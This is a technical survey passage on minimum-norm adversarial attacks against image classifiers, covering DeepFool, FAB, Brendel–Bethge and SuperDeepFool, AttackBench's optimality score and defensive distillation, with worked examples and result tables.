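Suppose the margin between the true class and one other class is a linear function, $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Its gradient is $w$ everywhere, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $w \cdot \delta$. Of all perturbations of length $s$, the one pointing directly against $w$ lowers the margin most, by $s\,\|w\|_2$. The margin reaches zero when $s\,\|w\|_2 = m(x)$, so the distance to the boundary and the perturbation that reaches it are

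$$d = \frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

With a margin of 3 and a gradient of $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, the distance to the estimated boundary is $3/5 = 0.6$ and the perturbation is $(-0.36, -0.48)$. It changes the linear estimate of the margin by $-1.08 - 1.92 = -3$, which brings it to zero. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies the margin and the gradient by 100, so the perturbation stays the same.

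With more than two classes, each wrong class $k$ has its own boundary, at distance $(f_y - f_k)/\|\nabla f_y - \nabla f_k\|_2$. The nearest boundary has the smallest ratio, and it need not be the runner-up's. In the earlier example, the runner-up's boundary was two units away and the third class's was one unit away, so the smallest ratio is correctly the third class's.

### DeepFool

The formula is exact for a linear classifier, apart from the pixel limits, but only an estimate for a neural network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, therefore apply it repeatedly:

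1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Estimate the distance to every wrong class's boundary.
3. Step to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, repeat from the new image.

Suppose the margin is $3 - 5s + s^2$ after moving a distance $s$ in a fixed direction. The boundary is then 0.69722 away in that direction.

| Step | Distance before the step | Margin there | Slope there | Distance after the step |
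|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | −3.8 | 0.6947 |
| 3 | 0.6947 | 0.0090 | −3.61 | 0.69722 |

Repeatedly stepping to a linear estimate of the boundary is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Each step lands slightly short of the boundary, so the label never changes. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which here gives a distance of 0.711.

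Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the attack usually needs fewer than three iterations. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's l2 norm and took 1.1 seconds to compute, while those of the older L-BFGS attack averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds. They describe the procedure as greedy and don't claim that it finds the smallest perturbation.

### A gradient for every class

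DeepFool needs the gradient of every logit, which takes one backward pass per class at each iteration. Three iterations therefore take 3 forward passes, plus 30 backward passes on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) or 3,000 on ImageNet (1,000 classes). Software can run the backward passes in parallel in one call, but the computation and memory required still grow with the number of classes.

The usual remedy is to consider fewer classes. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) includes the number of classes to test against in DeepFool's parameters. With ten candidates, an ImageNet step takes about as many passes as a CIFAR-10 step. However, the attack can miss the nearest boundary if that boundary belongs to a class that was left out because of its low score but has a steep gradient.

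Pass counts for DeepFool are hard to compare for this reason. One library's version averaged 1,341 backward passes per CIFAR-10 image, while Rony and colleagues report 25 gradients per image for Foolbox's version. On ImageNet they report 41, too few to compute a gradient for each of the 1,000 classes. Either that version tested a short list of classes, or all the gradients in a step were counted as one.

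### Measurements that disagree

Carlini and Wagner found that DeepFool's perturbations on ImageNet were 2.8 times as long as those of their own attack. Two years later, Rony and colleagues found that DeepFool's were 19% shorter than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The table gives mean l2 distances for successful attacks on undefended networks.

| Dataset | DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's test | Carlini–Wagner attack, same test | DeepFool, Rony and colleagues' test | Carlini–Wagner attack, same test |
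|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.97 (75.4% success) | 1.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.180 (99.7% success) | 0.154 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.3800 (98.5% success) | 0.4692 |

Both ImageNet tests used Inception v3 and 1,000 images that it classified correctly, but Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues used Foolbox's, with up to 100 iterations. Rony and colleagues also moved the Carlini–Wagner attack from TensorFlow to PyTorch, ran it with early stopping and probably attacked a differently trained copy of Inception v3. Between the two tests, the Carlini–Wagner distances rose by almost half and DeepFool's fell by more than half.

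DeepFool's 15 failures in the later ImageNet test can't explain its low mean. They were 1.5% of the images, so leaving them out would hide a large difference only if their distances were enormous. DeepFool also had a lower median (0.266) than Carlini–Wagner (0.398) and DDN with 1,000 steps (0.319), even though the median counts each failure as a long perturbation.

The two CIFAR-10 tests used the same architecture and got similar distances from the Carlini–Wagner attack, but their DeepFool distances differ almost fivefold, which suggests that the implementation matters. Cinà and colleagues also found that implementations of the same attack can give very different results.

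The gap between DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also depends on the network. On a larger undefended CIFAR-10 network, a Wide ResNet, Rony and colleagues measured a mean perturbation norm of 0.509 for DeepFool and 0.134 for Carlini–Wagner. The same Foolbox code for DeepFool therefore gave perturbations 3.8 times as long as Carlini–Wagner's on this network, but only 16% longer on another undefended network.

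### Weak results on adversarially trained networks

DeepFool did much worse than the Carlini–Wagner attack on all four defended networks in Rony and colleagues' tests. Robust accuracy was measured at radius 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Mean distance, DeepFool | Mean distance, Carlini–Wagner | Robust accuracy, DeepFool | Robust accuracy, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Madry | 4.96 | 2.08 | 93.1% | 73.0% |
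| MNIST, trained with DDN | 3.94 | 2.52 | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Madry | 1.49 | 0.69 | 64.7% | 57.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with DDN | 1.53 | 0.89 | 69.9% | 67.9% |

On MNIST, DeepFool even ranks the networks' robustness in the wrong order. It puts the Madry network slightly ahead of the DDN-trained one, while the Carlini–Wagner attack puts it 15 points behind. DeepFool also found no adversarial example for 8.4% of the images on the Madry network.

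### Why DeepFool's perturbations are too long

If we ignore the pixel limits, the shortest perturbation ends on the boundary and is perpendicular to it there. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested DeepFool against both conditions on CIFAR-10 networks. On a ResNet-18, most of DeepFool's perturbations could be shortened by about 10% before they stopped working. The angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular was about 27 degrees on a small network, but 82 degrees on the ResNet-18 and 78 on a Wide ResNet.

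The angle is wrong because DeepFool takes each step from the current image and does nothing to bring the result back towards the original. Suppose the first step changes two pixels by (0.6, 0), and the gradient there indicates that the label flips once the two changes sum to 1. The shortest step from (0.6, 0) to that line ends at (0.8, 0.2), a perturbation of length 0.825, whereas the shortest perturbation that reaches the line is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.707. DeepFool's perturbation is 17% too long, even though each step was the shortest available.

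### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein designed the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) to follow the boundary while staying close to the original image. FAB estimates the nearest boundary in the same way as DeepFool, but projects both the current image $x_k$ and the original image $x$ onto it. The next image is a weighted average of the two results:

$$x_{k+1} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x_k) + \alpha\,P(x), \qquad \alpha = \min\!\Big(\frac{d_k}{d_k+d_0},\; \alpha_{\max}\Big)$$

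Here $P$ is the projection, and $d_k$ and $d_0$ are the distances from the current and original images to the estimated boundary. The limit $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The pull towards the original image has to be weak because the linear estimate is reliable only near the current image.

FAB's projection takes the pixel limits into account. Suppose two pixels have values (0.9, 0.5) and the estimated boundary requires them to add up to 1.8. DeepFool's projection gives (1.1, 0.7), which clipping turns into (1.0, 0.7), so they add up to only 1.7. FAB's projection gives (1.0, 0.8), the closest valid point on the estimated boundary. Computing it takes about as much work as sorting the pixel values, which is little compared with a pass through a large network.

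FAB also lengthens each projection step by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to make crossing the boundary more likely. When the new image is misclassified, the attack saves it if it is the closest so far, then moves 10% of the way back to the original and continues. In the two-pixel example, the first misclassified image is at distance 0.818, the next two are at 0.780 and 0.760, and the tenth is at 0.716. The three-pass line search described earlier then removes most of the remaining excess distance.

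Each iteration runs a forward pass, computes the gradients for all classes, and runs another forward pass to check the new label. Croce and Hein count the gradients as one backward pass, which makes three passes per iteration. Counting one backward pass per class instead gives 12 passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,002 on ImageNet.

The attack also has a targeted version for datasets with many classes. This version considers only the boundary with one chosen class $t$, but it accepts any misclassification. It needs only the gradient of $f_t - f_y$, so each iteration takes three passes regardless of the number of classes. Code that differentiates the two logits separately needs two backward passes, for a total of four passes per iteration.

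Croce and Hein compared the l2 attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five radii each. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under Carlini–Wagner, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts and 36.4% under FAB with 10 restarts. FAB took 1,209 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, about a third of the Carlini–Wagner time. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB, with robust accuracy of 31.8% under PGD and 33.2% under FAB when each used 10 restarts.

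FAB uses only the ratio of margin to gradient, so inflated logits don't weaken the attack. Croce and Hein showed this on a defended CIFAR-10 network under l∞ attacks. PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% robust accuracy on the original network. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD left 12.9% with one step size and 2.5% with a larger one. FAB left 0.3% without any rescaling.

### The Brendel–Bethge attack

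An attack can also start on the other side of the boundary. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) start from an image that the network already assigns to another class, usually far from the original. In their experiments, this is the nearest such image in the dataset. The attack takes up to ten bisection steps along the line to the original to find a point near the boundary, then follows the boundary towards the original.

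At each step, the attack computes the margin $m$ at the current image $x'$ and its gradient $b$, then solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|x - x' - \delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b\cdot\delta = -m(x'), \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le r, \quad x'+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The step $\delta$ puts the image on the estimated boundary, as close to the original as possible. The limit $r$ keeps the step within the region where the linear estimate is reliable and is the only setting that needs tuning. The paper omits the minus sign from the boundary condition, and without it the step would move the image away from the boundary.

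In the two-pixel example, an attack starting at (0.8, 0.2) with steps of at most 0.2 moves along the line to (0.659, 0.341), (0.517, 0.483) and finally (0.5, 0.5). The perturbation's length falls from 0.825 to 0.742, 0.708 and 0.707.

Following the boundary is particularly useful on networks whose gradients are flat or misleading around the original images, because the attack never has to cross that region. The table gives median l2 distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per network.

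| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against l∞ attacks | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against l∞ attacks | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

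The new attack made its large gains on the two MNIST networks where the Carlini–Wagner attack did worst. Elsewhere, the new attack was at most 10% better than the best competing attack.

Brendel and colleagues report that the l2 version gets close to its final distance in about 10 to 20 queries. They chose the best settings separately for each number of queries, so a user with one fixed setting will probably need more. Results were 15% to 19% worse with one setting and one run than with eight settings and five repetitions.

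In l2 timings by Pintor and colleagues, the Brendel–Bethge attack was about as fast per forward pass as DDN and FMN. Solving the optimisation problem in each step therefore adds little to the running time, although they describe it as relatively demanding to compute. The attack's main drawback is that it needs a misclassified starting image.

### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool keeps DeepFool's steps and corrects the direction afterwards. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, giving an image $\tilde{x}$, and computes the gradient $w$ of the new class's logit minus the true class's logit there. It then replaces the image with

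$$x + \frac{(\tilde{x}-x)\cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w$$

The projection keeps only the part of the perturbation that is perpendicular to the boundary. In the two-pixel example, one projection turns (0.8, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.5), the shortest perturbation. A real boundary curves, so the projected image may be classified correctly again. If it is, the attack runs DeepFool from the projected image and projects again, repeating both steps until the projected image is misclassified.

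Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained ImageNet network:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: median distance | CIFAR-10: gradients | ImageNet: median distance | ImageNet: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 1.36 | 34 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 1.17 | 52,000 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
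| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 0.81 | 900 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.80 | 49 |

SuperDeepFool finds perturbations about 41% smaller than DeepFool's on ImageNet and almost two-thirds smaller on CIFAR-10, using fewer than twice as many gradients. Its perturbations are only slightly smaller than those of FAB and FMN, so its main advantage over them is speed.

The size of that advantage is uncertain. The counts for DDN, FMN and ALMA are fixed budgets, not the number of steps they needed to get close to their final distances. In Pintor and colleagues' tests, DDN and FMN often needed fewer than 30 steps. The counts also leave out forward passes. DeepFool's 14 gradients would cover all ten CIFAR-10 classes only once, so here too the attack probably considered fewer classes or the count grouped several gradients together.

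SuperDeepFool isn't always the strongest attack. On the MNIST network trained with IBP, it found adversarial examples for every image at a median distance of 1.37 with 52 gradients, while ALMA reached 1.26 with 1,000. FAB and DeepFool had medians of 3.34 and 5.31 on the same network. On the two larger CIFAR-10 networks, SuperDeepFool's perturbations were still about 44 and 37 degrees from perpendicular to the decision boundary, so shorter ones probably exist nearby.

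## Comparing attacks under an equal budget of passes

Most comparisons come from papers that introduced one of the attacks compared. Each paper used its own networks, step limits and software, and the new attack usually performed best. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, runs many attacks on the same networks with the same limit on passes.

### Why published comparisons disagree

How attacks compare can depend on the network. ALMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack had similar results on CIFAR-10 but very different ones on the CROWN-IBP network. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that results are also hard to compare across papers because some report the success rate at one radius and others the median distance. The median can also hide failures, since an attack that breaks 51 images out of 100 and fails on the other 49 can have the same median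 as one that breaks all 100.

Budgets and software also vary. In the tests with per-image tuning, FMN had twice as many passes as DDN. Two versions of DeepFool gave mean distances that differed by a factor of almost five on similar CIFAR-10 networks.

### How AttackBench runs an attack

AttackBench puts each network inside a wrapper, a small program that the attack uses as if it were the network itself. For each image, the wrapper does the following:

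1. It counts every forward and backward pass.
2. It saves the closest misclassified image that the attack has tried so far.
3. After 2,000 passes, it returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, whatever the attack submits.

The third rule stops the search without changing the attack's code, which can keep looping to no effect. The second rule helps attacks that return their last image when an earlier one was closer. Someone who runs the same library without the wrapper gets the last image, so the score can overstate how well the software performs.

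Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the original authors' code. They kept the default settings for most attacks. The main exception was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they shortened so that its search for the penalty weight fit into 2,000 passes. Fixed-radius attacks searched over ten radii within the same limit.

The tests used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on five networks and 5,000 ImageNet images on four. One network in each group is undefended. The four defended CIFAR-10 networks are:

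- one with a certified defence;
- one with confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which aims to resist kinds of attack absent from training;
- one with k-winners-take-all, which makes the network discontinuous and masks its gradients;
- one with adversarial training on additional data.

The team tested 42 l2 implementations on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet, where they left out some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10. The paper reports 815 experiments across all norms, but its own counts (102 implementations on five networks and 35 on four) add up to 650.

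### Deriving the optimality score

The score compares areas under robustness curves. A hypothetical best attack matches, for each image, the shortest distance that any implementation found. Its curve reaches zero at $\varepsilon_0$, the longest of these distances. Let $A^*$ be the area under this curve and $A_a$ the area under the curve of attack $a$, both measured from 0 to $\varepsilon_0$.

An attack that finds nothing leaves robust accuracy at the clean accuracy $\rho$ for every radius, so its area is the rectangle $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$. The score is the share of the possible reduction in area that the attack achieves:

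$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

An attack's score on a network is 0 if it finds no adversarial examples and 1 if it matches the best attack. Its overall score is the mean over the networks. The published formula has the accuracy at $\varepsilon_0$ where the clean accuracy should be, but the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, and Scionis and colleagues print the formula correctly.

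The example below has a pool of two attacks and five images. The network already misclassifies the first image. Attack A's distances come from the earlier robustness curve example.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Area from 0 to 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
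| Score | 97.8% | 87.0% | 100% |

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is 1.2 and the clean accuracy is 0.8, so the rectangle has area 0.96. Each area is the mean distance, with distances above 1.2 counted as 1.2. Attack A scores $(0.96-0.51)/(0.96-0.50) = 0.978$, and attack B scores $0.40/0.46 = 0.870$.

The fifth image does not lower attack A's score, even though A's perturbation there is longer than B's, because the area is computed only up to 1.2. The score would be the same if A had failed on that image, but the failure would lower the success rate, which AttackBench reports separately.

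The most robust image also affects how much errors on the other images lower the score. If both attacks needed a distance of 5 on the fifth image, $\varepsilon_0$ would be 5 and attack B's score would rise from 87.0% to 97.8%, with the same errors on the other images. The score alone therefore doesn't show how much longer an attack's perturbations are than the best ones. As a rough guide, if the best distances average a third of $\varepsilon_0$, an attack whose perturbations are all 10% longer than the best ones scores about 95%.

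### The l2 ranking

The table shows the scores, in percent, of the five highest-scoring attacks for each dataset. The figures are the same in the AAAI 2025 paper and its extended version.

| Dataset | Attack | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 92.9 | 998 | 998 | 278 |
| CIFAR-10 | Auto-PGD with radius search | 92.9 | 775 | 755 | 709 |
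| CIFAR-10 | Targeted Auto-PGD with radius search | 92.2 | 522 | 482 | 642 |
| CIFAR-10 | PDGD | 91.7 | 994 | 994 | 280 |
| CIFAR-10 | FMN | 90.8 | 998 | 998 | 275 |
| ImageNet | DDN | 98.6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 336 |
| ImageNet | Targeted Auto-PGD with radius search | 98.1 | 670 | 650 | 325 |
| ImageNet | Basic iterative method with radius search | 97.3 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,252 |
| ImageNet | FMN | 97.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 363 |
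| ImageNet | Auto-PGD with radius search | 95.9 | 1,000 | 990 | 334 |

DDN ranks first on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the top five attacks are within about two points of one another. Scores are higher on ImageNet, but its pool has only nine implementations, which makes the best distances easier to match, and the CIFAR-10 average includes two networks on which even strong attacks did badly. The higher scores therefore don't show that the ImageNet networks are easier to attack well.

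The five lowest scores on CIFAR-10 are from Foolbox's DeepFool (40.6), the single-step fast gradient method (37.9), the ART library's DeepFool (32.3), Foolbox's Brendel–Bethge attack (30.9) and ART's basic iterative method (22.6). The Brendel–Bethge score is weak evidence about the algorithm. On the undefended network, the attack made 634 forward passes and no backward ones, so it apparently never got a usable starting image.

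The extended version by Cinà and colleagues gives scores for each CIFAR-10 network, and these scores change the comparison considerably. "Calibrated" means the confidence-calibrated network, and "extra data" means the one trained with additional data.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified | Calibrated | k-winners-take-all | Extra data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
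| Auto-PGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 98.9 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 97.5 | 92.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary, AdvLib | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |

ALMA has the highest score on the network with extra data and ties for the highest on the undefended one, but it does badly on two of the others. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack scores almost zero on k-winners-take-all, where a linear estimate of the boundary is useless. Without that network, its mean would be 94.0, second only to DDN at 95.3. The overall ranking therefore favours attacks that never fail badly. This suits testing unknown defences, but for an ordinary adversarially trained network, the last of the five network columns is more useful.

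The Carlini–Wagner attack was run with at most 2,000 passes, a ninetieth of its usual maximum. It scores within a few points of the best attacks on the undefended network and the network trained with extra data, but is far behind them on the certified network.

### What the software does to a score

DDN's first place depends on the version. AdvLib's DDN-NQ and Foolbox's DDN both average 92.9, but AdvLib's DDN averages only 88.5. "NQ" probably stands for "no quantisation", meaning that the attack skips DDN's rounding to the 256 levels of an image file. That would fit the gap between AdvLib's two versions, which is 15.6 points on the calibrated network but only 0.3 on the network with extra data. Adversarial examples are likely to be farther away on the second network, so rounding would matter less. If so, the version that Rony and colleagues published is at a disadvantage in AttackBench, which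 doesn't require a valid image file.

Other gaps between versions of one attack are wider. The table gives means over the five CIFAR-10 networks.

| Attack | Stronger version | Score | Weaker version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Foolbox | 88.3 | ART | 22.6 |
| FMN | AdvLib | 90.8 | Foolbox | 53.9 |
| PGD | Torchattacks | 83.0 | AdvLib | 54.7 |
| Auto-PGD | Original code | 92.9 | ART | 71.5 |

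No library has the best implementation of every attack. Cinà and colleagues find that most of the top entries come from AdvLib, Foolbox and the attacks' original code, but AdvLib has the weakest implementation of PGD and Foolbox has the weakest of FMN.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's Auto-PGD scores 95.9 and the original code scores 36.2. AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original code uses cross-entropy, but this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On CIFAR-10, the original code with cross-entropy scored slightly higher than AdvLib's version (92.9 against 90.8), and Croce and Hein found that the two losses scored within a point of each other on their l2 networks, one of which was an ImageNet network. The paper doesn't report a test of both programs with the same loss, which would settle the question.

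Default restarts can also use up the budget. Cinà and colleagues attribute the low l1 score of ART's Auto-PGD to its five starting points, which probably also contribute to the l2 gap in the table. That gap comes almost entirely from the three networks on which ART's version scored below 60.

The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point, and Torchattacks' DeepFool crashes on certain labels.

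A few of the published scores for individual networks can't be right. Torchattacks' Auto-PGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on the undefended network, and its success rate was 5.2%, so it can only have succeeded on images that the network already misclassified. By the formula its score should be 0, but the table gives 66.2. Its scores on the other four networks are between 56 and 71, also after a single forward pass. This problem hardly affects the leading attacks, which found adversarial examples for at least 99% of images on average. But when an attack's success rate is low, a middling score doesn't show that it performed moderately well.

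### Passes against seconds

The summary table mixes two kinds of average. Its passes are means over the five CIFAR-10 networks, while its seconds match the slowest network, which for all five leading attacks is the one with extra data. The times must be for one batch of 128 images, since 2,000 passes took under four seconds on the smallest network. A fair comparison takes the passes and the seconds from the same network, here the one with extra data:

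| Attack and software | Score | Passes | Seconds | Milliseconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, AdvLib | 96.6 | 1,998 | 278 | 139 |
| ALMA, AdvLib | 98.4 | 1,998 | 281 | 140 |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary, AdvLib | 95.6 | 1,979 | 288 | 145 |
| Auto-PGD, AdvLib | 95.7 | 1,990 | 277 | 139 |
| Auto-PGD, original code | 96.0 | 1,850 | 709 | 383 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, AdvLib | 96.8 | 1,262 | 184 | 145 |
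| Targeted Auto-PGD, original code | 97.5 | 1,338 | 642 | 480 |

In AdvLib, a pass takes 139 to 145 milliseconds for every attack, including the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, so the number of passes predicts the running time to within about 5%. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looked more than three times as slow as its rivals when Pintor and colleagues divided its time by forward passes alone, because most of its passes are backward.

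The original Auto-PGD code takes almost three times as long per pass as AdvLib's version, which is as fast as DDN. Its 709 seconds in the summary table therefore reflect the implementation, not the algorithm. The main reason for the difference may be that AdvLib uses a separate radius for each image. Software overhead takes up a larger share of the running time on small networks. On the certified network, the original code took 74 seconds for 792 passes, while AdvLib's DDN took under four seconds for 1,998.

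The score doesn't take into account how many passes an attack leaves unused. On the undefended network, one version of a trust-region attack from 2018 scored 87.6 with 81 passes. The same version broke 39% of images on the network with extra data, so it is a quick first check at best. Testing at a single limit of 2,000 passes also leaves the ranking at 200 or 20,000 unknown. Scionis and colleagues add that giving every attack the same number of passes wastes some on attacks that converge early, which matters most when several attacks share one budget.

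Passes through the same network can take different amounts of computation. Hou and colleagues observed that an attack's image changes little from one step to the next, so most layers receive almost the same input. Their method, Spiking-PGD, stores each layer's last output and reuses it unless the layer's input has changed by more than a set fraction, such as 5%.

Reusing an output would normally block the gradient, because software treats the stored value as a constant. Spiking-PGD therefore passes the gradient back through the layer manually. On a ResNet-18 with three image datasets, it reduced accuracy more than PGD and two related attacks did at every level of computation, and its advantage was largest at small budgets. Adversarial training with Spiking-PGD reached nearly the same accuracy as standard adversarial training with PGD, using less than 30% of the reported computation.

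These figures measure layer operations, not seconds. Reusing a layer saves work in the forward pass, but the attack still has to do the multiplication that carries the gradient back through that layer. Since the two passes take about the same arithmetic, the attack's total work can fall by at most about half, and the 30% probably leaves out the backward work. The experiments also use l∞ steps at a fixed radius. Minimum-norm l2 attacks with shrinking steps might benefit as much or more, because their late steps barely move the image, but Hou and colleagues didn't test any. AttackBench's wrapper would count two passes for every step of such an attack, no matter how few layers the attack recomputed.

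### The best attack in the pool and the true minimum

A score of 100% means that an attack matches the smallest distance found by the pool, which is only an upper bound on the true minimum. The pool has 42 l2 implementations that each use up to 2,000 passes, or up to 84,000 in total, on a CIFAR-10 image. But all of these attacks follow gradients, so they may all miss the same adversarial example. If a new attack finds closer examples, AttackBench recomputes the scores, and the older attacks' scores fall. Only exact solvers can measure how far the bound is from the true minimum, and they work only on small networks.

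*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compared PGD with an exact solver on MNIST under the l∞ norm. The table shows four networks with the same small convolutional architecture, each trained to resist perturbations of the radius shown. Errors are the percentage of test images that the network gets wrong. The last column is the share of images for which an adversarial perturbation exists but PGD did not find one.

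| Radius | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 43% |

PGD was far more likely to miss an image when the image's nearest adversarial example lay close to the radius, and these misses do the least harm to a search over radii.

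Exact results for l2 are rarer because the same kind of solver works poorly for that norm. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018), it exceeded the two-minute limit per image on almost every image. The paper instead gets exact l2 distances by using the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is linear inside each one. If the nearest decision boundary is closer than the edge of the image's own region, the distance to that flat boundary is the true minimum.

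This condition rarely holds in an ordinary network. The paper's training method pushes the edges of the regions away from the images. On a traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, it gave the exact distance for 12,596 of 12,630 test images, compared with about 1% for the same network with ordinary training. It did not give the exact distance for any image with the convolutional network on the same data.

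On those 12,596 images, the Carlini–Wagner l2 attack found perturbations at least 10% longer than the minimum for 2,330 images and at least 20% longer for 1,145. The worst was 235% longer. The attack took 16,327 seconds, and the exact method took 1,701. Such a network should be easy to attack, because the gradient is constant between the image and the boundary, so a single DeepFool-style step would reach the boundary. The errors therefore probably come from the attack's optimiser and its search for the penalty weight. A pool of attacks that included DeepFool would have corrected most of them.

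Marro and Lombardi compared the best result from a pool of attacks with the exact distance, though for l∞. The pool's distances exceeded the exact ones by a few percent on average, and typically by less. The difference was below 1/255, the smallest step in an image file, for 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. A straight-line fit from the pool's distances to the exact ones explained more than 99% of the variation, so an evaluator could correct for most of the excess. The pool's errors were no more predictable with longer, stronger attack settings than with faster ones.

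The exact solver used most of the roughly 45,000 processor-core hours that the comparison took, while the faster attack settings ran in about eight hours on a home computer. The solver still didn't finish on 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, and the comparison excludes these images, which may well be the harder ones. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training classified only about half of the images correctly. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in AttackBench has about 36 million parameters, and nobody has used an exact solver to measure how far its best-known distances are from the true ones.

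## Strong attacks as baselines for testing defences

Proposing a defence amounts to claiming that most images have no adversarial example within some distance. A failed attack is evidence for this claim only to the extent that the attack was likely to find such an example if one existed.

Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that an image does or doesn't have an adversarial example within the radius, and then an attack on it fails. The chance that one exists after all depends on the quality of the attack:

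| Share of existing adversarial examples that the attack finds | Chance that one exists after the attack fails |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% |

The evaluator learns almost nothing when the weakest attack fails. For a new defence, nobody knows how often an attack will find adversarial examples that exist. An attack that finds 95% of the adversarial examples for an ordinary network may find 1% of those for a defended one, because the defence has disrupted the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

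Evaluators start with attacks that have worked on many other networks, and run them at several radii for many steps. For l2, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) starting with the Carlini–Wagner attack and then adapting it to the defence. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. A limit such as AttackBench's 2,000 passes, though fair for comparing attacks, is therefore not a good reason to stop attacking a defence.

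### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner used their attacks to test a defence that had looked very strong. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's probabilities. Their version uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

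A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The logits (10, 0, −2) give the first class a probability of 0.99995 at $T=1$ and only 0.36 at $T=100$. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on these probabilities, still at the high temperature.
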